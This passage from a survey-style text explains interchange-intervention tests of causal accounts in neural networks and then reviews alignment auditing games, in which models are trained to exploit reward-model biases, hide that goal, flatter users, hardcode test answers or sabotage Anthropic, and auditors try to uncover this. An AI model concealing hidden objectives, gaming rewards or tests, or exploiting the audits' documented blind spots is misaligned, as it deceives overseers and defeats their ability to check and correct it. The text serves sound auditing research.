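3. Run the algorithm on one input, the base, but give one variable the value it has on another input, the source. Make the matching swap in the network and check that the two outputs agree.

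The swap in the third step, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching combined with a prediction of the result. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it adds the first two, then the third. With 1, 2, 3 as the base and 4, 5, 6 as the source, replacing the base's first sum with the source's gives (4 + 5) + 3 = 12. If an activation holds the first sum, patching it should also give 12. Patching an activation that held the total of all three would give 15.

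Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. With n possible inputs,

IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[N(b, s) = H(b, s)]

where N(b, s) is the network's output on base b after the swap from source s, H(b, s) is the algorithm's, and 1[…] is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

Exclusive-or is a convenient example. It takes two inputs, A and B, and answers yes if exactly one of them is 1. One way to compute it is "A or B, but not both". Another is "A without B, or B without A". Here is an invented network with two layers, which answers yes if its output is at least 1:

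u₁ = ReLU(A − B), u₂ = ReLU(B − A), u₃ = ReLU(A + B − 1)

v₁ = u₁ + u₂ + u₃, v₂ = u₃

output = v₁ − v₂

| A, B | u₁, u₂, u₃ | v₁, v₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher maps "A without B" to u₁ and "B without A" to u₂. She takes A = B = 1 as the base and A = 1, B = 0 as the source, and replaces u₁ with its value from the source. The network's output becomes 2 − 1 = 1, so it answers yes, as the algorithm predicts. The network and the algorithm agree on all 16 pairs of base and source, for u₂ as well as u₁, so the IIA is 1.

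A second researcher maps "A or B" to v₁ and "both" to v₂, and she also gets an IIA of 1 for each variable. Each researcher could claim to have found the algorithm, and neither would have a failed test that cast doubt on her claim.

The test can still reject a bad mapping. If the first researcher had mapped "A without B" to v₁, only 10 of the 16 swaps would have matched, giving an IIA of 0.625. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats a score below 100% as a sign that the algorithm approximately describes the network. That interpretation overstates the match here, because answering at random would score about 0.5.

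The two accounts of this network are easy to reconcile because one describes the first layer and the other the second, but accounts of real cases are often harder to reconcile.

### How many accounts pass the tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. They used two methods to search one network, which had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive-or.

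In the first search, they listed the network's circuits, which are parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output, and found 85 that still gave the right answers after they deleted everything else. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. In the other search, they started from algorithms and looked for mappings to the network with a perfect IIA. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 such mappings, with at least one for each algorithm.

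When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping.

These counts overstate the disagreement. In another network of the same shape, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for exclusive-or, and four passed. "A without B, or B without A" was not one of them. All four depend on whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Two of them use the same neurons and differ only in that one labels them "both" and "neither" while the other labels them "not both" and "at least one". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes an even more trivial source of variety, in which adding an idle variable to a circuit produces a new circuit that is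 just as faithful.

Nobody can search a large model completely, but two papers suggest that different causal accounts can fit large models too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with network size that some very different ones produce nearly the same output. A small difference in output doesn't change the answer if the model scores that answer well above the alternatives. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident, perhaps because many different edits can change an uncertain answer.

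A network can also have several real circuits for the same output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a study of Llama-2 7B in which parallel pathways all wrote the answer during chain-of-thought reasoning. This is another case of overdetermination, and a complete account would list every pathway.

Other differences come from the researcher's choices. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in how to analyse a circuit and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so they can't all be the same mechanism described differently.

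### Why a flexible mapping can fit anything

Méloux and colleagues restricted their mappings to individual neurons or groups of them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) instead allows a mapping to re-encode a layer's activations in any reversible way. The researcher swaps part of the re-encoded activation, converts the result back and runs the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search is the special case in which the re-encoding is linear.

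Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that each layer has, for every possible answer, some activation that would make the network give that answer. The other three are that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can, that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that the network solves the task.

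The proof builds the mapping as follows:

1. Since no two inputs share an activation, each activation identifies its input. Anything the algorithm would compute from that input could therefore be looked up from the activation. The mapping re-encodes activations so that each number in the new code identifies the input by itself.
2. A swap combines one number from the source with the rest of the code from the base. If no real input produces this mixture, the mapping is still free to convert it back into any unused activation.
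3. The mapping converts it into an activation for which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The unused activations can't run out, because there are uncountably many of them and only a countable number of inputs and swaps.

In the exclusive-or network, such a mapping could convert a mixture into something close to the activations for A = 1, B = 0 whenever the algorithm predicted yes, and close to those for A = B = 0 whenever it predicted no. The score would be perfect, but the mapping would be computing the algorithm's prediction, and the network would only be turning that prediction into an output.

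Requiring the mapping to be linear blocks this construction. A linear mapping can't send each mixture to a separately chosen place, because the codes for the base and the source already determine where their mixture goes. It can therefore fail, so its successes are informative. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction reveals nothing about a network without some assumption about how the network encodes information.

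The theorem proves that a mapping exists, but not that anyone could find it. In one experiment, Sutter and colleagues tried to match a network to an algorithm that only stores its first input for later. With 1.28 million training examples, the mapping's IIA stayed near 50%. With 1,000, its IIA on those same examples exceeded 99%, which suggests that the mapping had memorised them.

### Tests on untrained networks

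Sutter and colleagues also tried flexible mappings on networks that couldn't do the task, a case the theorem does not cover. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the milk. Their algorithm checks the order in which the names appear, then picks the recipient's name. With a complex enough mapping, the IIA was near perfect in models of every size they tested, even before training, when the models had random weights and had learned nothing.

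However, the mapping had learned to recognise particular names. When the researchers tested it on names absent from its training data, it failed on the untrained model but still scored perfectly on the trained one, where a linear mapping also scored fairly well. Testing on new names distinguished a network that had learned something about the task from one that had not, which the ordinary test had failed to do.

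Random networks are a useful control for other methods too, as in Makelov and colleagues' test with random perceptron weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated measures of interpretability don't distinguish trained transformers from random ones. A high score on such a measure is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found something the model learned.

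If a method also succeeds on a random network, its success on a trained network doesn't show that training produced the proposed algorithm. The edited activation may still have affected the output, since changing an activation can change the output even in a random network.

Simple mappings have sometimes passed a related check. Geiger and colleagues compared two networks on a hard set of logic problems about whether one sentence followed from another. A version of BERT answered 88% correctly, and its activations partly matched a step-by-step logical algorithm. A simpler network answered 46% correctly and showed no such match. The mappings only picked out locations in each network, so they could not supply structure that the network lacked.

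### How to choose between accounts

Philosophers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe early theories on which a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping links its states to those of the computation. Critics replied with triviality arguments, which hold that if any mapping will do, almost every physical system carries out almost any computation. These arguments convinced many philosophers that the definition needed stricter conditions.

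The obvious condition to add is that mappings must be simple. In the Pythia experiments, the scores of linear mappings followed the model's performance fairly closely during training, while flexible mappings scored near 100% throughout. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, which a linear mapping could miss. They admit they can't formally justify their intuitive preference for the linear results.

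Requiring a simple mapping is not enough by itself either. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), even a linear mapping can combine causally unrelated features so that they appear to be a variable in the algorithm, much as Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction combined two unrelated numbers. In one of the paper's tests, a more flexible linear mapping made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

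Success on new inputs and new interventions is a better test, because a mapping that has memorised answers will fail it. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think generalisation and prediction are the most promising place to look for a solution. Exclusive-or has only four inputs, which leaves little to generalise to and may be one reason so many accounts survived in the small networks. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of surviving accounts fell, though there was no clear further drop beyond four gates. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why. They also found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

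Researchers could also accept more than one account. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable if the goal is to predict and control a network. They compare it to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics posit different things but make identical predictions. As with Sophie's red and scarlet targets, several descriptions can be right at different levels of detail. Each account still has to predict what interventions will do. If two accounts predict different results for the same swap, a researcher can make the swap and reject at least one of them.

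*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions need not show where the network represents each variable. An auditor who wants to monitor or remove a particular state needs to know where it is, so they may need evidence beyond a perfect score on the whole algorithm.

### Algorithms and individual causes

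Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that, under its assumptions and with no limit on how complex mappings can be, a researcher could match the school method of addition perfectly to a network that adds in some other way, because the school method gives the right answers. Haiku's report that it "carried the 1" would then count as faithful, and so would a description of any other correct method. Researchers therefore need some limit on mappings before they can call such an explanation false.

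With such a limit, a researcher can test the remark. She could look for a simple direction that represents the carry in one set of sums, then swap it in new sums. Adding a carry should raise the tens digit by one and leave the last digit unchanged. Dalton's experiment on Olmo came close to this, and its 64 failures are evidence against at least one way of storing the carry. If a thorough search of this kind failed on Haiku, the failure would be better evidence against a carry than the attribution graph, which may have missed one.

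Claims about individual causes are much safer than claims about a whole algorithm. Replacing Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature changed the year in a citation, and any account of how Haiku adds has to be consistent with that result. Karvonen and Marks reduced racial bias in hiring decisions without knowing what algorithm the models used to assess a CV, and an applicant who suspects discrimination doesn't need to know it either.

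Even these claims depend on how the researcher chose the edit. Karvonen and Marks did not train their directions to change the hiring decisions. If they had trained a flexible mapping until the decisions changed, the mapping itself could have supplied the new decisions, and the result would have been little evidence about whether the model normally used race.

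## Do internal methods find more than questions and behavioural tests?

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance, but someone checking a new model for hidden aims may not know what to look for. They could use internal methods, but talking to the model, varying the prompts or searching the training data usually takes less work. Researchers use auditing games to compare these approaches. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and investigators who don't know the objective try to find it with different tools.

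### The reward-model game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that several later studies reused. Samuel Marks and colleagues made up 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that these biases were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five. The behaviours have nothing in common except the belief that reward models favour them, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned a general goal of pleasing reward models. At first it readily admitted this, so they also trained it to keep the goal secret. Lindsey and colleagues studied this same model when it suggested chocolate for a soup.

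Four teams investigated the model, with different levels of access to it and to its training data. After investigating freely, each team was told about one of the odd behaviours and had to explain its root cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the one that failed was the only team without access to the training data.

The teams got some evidence by talking to the model. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, and when a team began the model's reply with the opening of a "hidden scratchpad", the model sometimes wrote that it should avoid mentioning reward models. But the breakthrough came when the teams found the small part of the training data that described the biases. They could then read the full list or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject.

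On the best team, one researcher found this data in 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The team gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the active features until one led to the documents. A semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, found the documents equally well from the same sentence. The feature may have been active only because the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly.

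The sparse autoencoder was more useful when the researchers started from a behaviour. When the model wrote a recipe for a chocolate omelette, its active features included some for reward-model biases. The researchers switched these features on and off and found that the features helped cause the model to add the chocolate. A semantic search of the training data could not have provided this link, because searching for text resembling the recipe found only more recipes.

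Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the performance of four teams. It also warns that in real cases there may be no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with a model.

### Automated auditors

Human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced them with an AI agent. The agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It won the reward-model game in 13% of runs, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. The researchers developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on others.

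Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the sparse autoencoder helped only if its own training data included the documents about the biases, so it may have been little more than a complicated way to search for them.

To avoid this problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on generic text that did not include those documents. They then had agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 play the game with different sets of tools. To win, an agent had to establish that the model knew about the biases as a documented phenomenon. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time when they had the natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time when they did not, even with other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder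 did not reliably help under any conditions.

In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the natural language autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations until one referred to this as a known reward-model bias. Agents could find odd behaviours by chatting with the model, and the autoencoder did not significantly increase the number they found. Its descriptions helped them work out what the behaviours had in common.

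Plain search did very well when agents had only the pretraining data, which contained the documents. Agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder did not improve on this. Agents with the full training data did worse because they expected the problem to come from later training and mostly searched there. The natural language autoencoder did help these agents.

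It is less clear that the descriptions came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so its own weights contained what that model had learned from the documents. It might have identified a chocolate recipe and produced the rest of the description from those weights, much as Li and colleagues' verbalizers stated facts that the verbalizers had learned but the models they described had not. Such a description could still help an auditor discover the goal, since both models had learned it, but it would not be evidence that the goal was active while the audited model wrote the recipe.

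Verbalizers trained on a later layer provide some evidence against this explanation. They mentioned individual biases but not reward models, although they presumably had the same knowledge in their weights. A more direct check would be to feed activations from an ordinary copy of Haiku to the verbalizer and see how often it still mentions reward-model bias.

### When simpler methods do as well or better

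In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on many more models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using either a weaker or stronger method. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the behaviour.

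| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools need no access to activations. The same techniques gave no improvement when the agent had to think of the prompts itself, without the helper model.

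On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. With the stronger training, internal tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Agents noticed one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it. They noticed it in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle, but also in 15 with each of two tools that did not use the model's internals. None of the internal tools helped agents find another behaviour, which was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When agents had models with this behaviour write the user's messages, the models produced users who said they worked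 at Anthropic, and the agents found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

Most of the internal tools were at a disadvantage here because they used activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts mentioned Anthropic, the activations may have contained nothing relevant. The comparison therefore depends partly on which text each tool was applied to, and an internal tool applied to the users' messages might have done better.

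Agents also failed to use good evidence. One model hardcoded the answers to software tests, and the sparse autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty made models confess to faults they didn't have, which led agents to investigate the wrong things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that activation oracles did not clearly help interpretability agents in another study.

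The task in *AuditBench* is to find out what a model does, which suits behavioural tests. Internal methods might have a larger advantage when the task is to find information a model has but doesn't disclose. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three kinds of secret. In one, the model gave advice that assumed the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. The best technique in every setting was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less. These models could evidently put their secrets into words, which is the easiest case for methods that work through text.

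*Pando* (2026) points out that an internal tool can seem useful just because it leads the auditor to ask better questions. The study therefore used models that explained their decisions truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and gave the methods it compared the same record of questions and answers. When explanations were truthful, prompting alone did as well as or better than every internal method. When they were misleading or missing, gradient-based attribution stood out. This method estimates how strongly parts of the computation affect the output. The result for misleading or missing explanations is more relevant to unreported causes, since a model that truthfully explains its decisions leaves less for internal methods to find.

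The results also depend on which behaviour is hidden. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 medical models with planted biases. All three internal tools helped agents find racial bias, but steering made the agents less likely to find age bias.

Some useful methods fall between internal and behavioural ones. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares a model's output probabilities before and after fine-tuning. The study used an open copy of the reward-model game, built on Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic had found that simple black-box methods failed to uncover the hidden objective in this copy. The comparison revealed words related to at least a third of the 52 biases. On Spanish text, for instance, it revealed words for colours, because one supposed bias favoured Spanish responses that contained a colour word. The method needs the original model but not activations.

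Researchers have also compared internal tools with one another. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an agent judged 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was representing in six conversations. The agent did about as well with the J-lens as with a natural language autoencoder in four conversations, and worse with the J-lens in the other two. But the correct answers came from the study that introduced natural language autoencoders, which favours that method. No agent was tested without an internal tool, so the comparison can't show whether the J-lens was better than ordinary questioning.

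Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests closer to the problem of unreported causes, including one that checks whether the autoencoder's descriptions reveal that a hint misled the model. Scores on all the tests improved early in the autoencoder's training, but longer training made some of the auditing scores worse. The verbalizer trained longest may therefore not be the best one for an audit.

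### What auditing games can show

Auditing games have a correct answer, unlike the case studies of ordinary models. But the researchers know only what they trained into the model, not how the network produces each output. In the reward-model game, the hidden goal is the expected explanation for the chocolate, but cooking features contributed more in the soup example. An auditor could therefore win the game by naming the goal and still overstate how much it contributed to a particular answer.

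Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a natural problem might be spread more widely. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results can vary significantly with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to natural behaviours. However, planted behaviours may be harder to find by questioning, because researchers often train models with planted behaviours to resist confessing, and a model with a natural bias may have had no such training.

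Most games also involve only models with something to find, so they can't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. That is encouraging, but an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both of these a quarter of the time. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing.

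### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it can establish | Can it find an unexpected cause? | Typical error | Access needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the reasoning | What the model wrote before answering | Yes, if the model mentions it | Missing an influence the model left out | The full reasoning text | Very low |
| Asking afterwards | What reason the model gives | Yes, if the model reports it | Accepting a plausible but false reason | Chat | Very low |
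| Changing the prompt | That part of the input affects the answer | Only among the changes tried | Mistaking random variation for an effect | Chat | Low to moderate, with repeated runs |
| Probes | That activations contain a chosen property | No | Finding information the model doesn't use | Activations and labelled examples | Low |
| Patching | That changing an activation changes the output | It can locate one but not name it | Missing a cause that has a backup, or creating an unnatural pathway | Reading and editing activations | Low for one edit, high for a full search |
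| Attribution graphs | A hypothesis about the steps behind one output | Yes | Missing steps, or steps the model doesn't use | Weights, activations and a trained replacement model | High |
| Verbalizers | A hypothesis about what an activation represents | Yes | False but convincing details | Activations and a trained verbalizer | High |

The methods most likely to suggest an unexpected cause don't test it. Patching and changing the prompt can test a cause, but the researcher needs some idea of what to change. An audit therefore usually needs at least one method to suggest causes and at least one to test them.

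Limited computing power also restricts what auditors can examine. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning stage of training a natural language autoencoder took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that describing every token becomes impractical in conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens, because each description is about 500 tokens long. When OpenAI researchers compared two models with a sparse autoencoder, testing the effect of every feature would have taken too much compute, so they tested only the features whose activity differed most between the models. They acknowledge that this can miss the features that matter most, and they now use attribution to choose which ones to test.

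### When a search finds nothing

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability p that a model has a hidden objective. Let s be the chance that the audit would find the objective if it existed, and assume that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability becomes

P(hidden objective | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

If a model has a 50% chance of having a hidden objective and an audit finds none, that chance falls only to 46% when the audit's success rate is 15%, the best rate that agents with a natural language autoencoder reached without training data. With a success rate of 58%, the rate for the best tool in *AuditBench*, it falls to 30%. An audit would need to find 95% of hidden objectives to lower it to about 5%.

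Repeating a weak audit with the same tool may not help much, because the attempts can share a blind spot. If attempts were independent, twenty with a 15% chance of success each would all fail only 4% of the time. In the reward-model game, the verbalizers trained on a later layer of the model didn't mention reward models, and running them again would probably not have changed that. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can develop blind spots for particular concepts. The J-lens may miss a misaligned behaviour so well practised that it bypasses the J-space. A failed intervention is also weak evidence that its target isn't a cause, because another cause may be enough to produce the same output.

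In practice, auditors don't know s, because someone looking for an unknown objective has no examples on which to measure a tool's accuracy. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) makes this point and suggests ranking an oracle's answers by confidence, then checking the most confident ones by hand. The ranking put correct answers above incorrect ones at least 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order. It would help auditors use their time well, but they would still miss many correct answers.

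Auditors can estimate s by planting objectives in copies of the model, but the estimate will be too high if planted objectives are easier to find than unplanted ones. The estimate also depends heavily on how auditors plant the objectives. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools for the same 14 behaviours ranged from 22.2% with the hardest combination of training methods to 51.3% with the easiest.

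An audit that finds nothing is more informative when it tests a narrow claim and the auditors have shown that their method finds that kind of problem. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audits would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company. If such an audit finds nothing, that is some evidence that the model isn't openly attempting sabotage, but much weaker evidence that it isn't hiding its aims.
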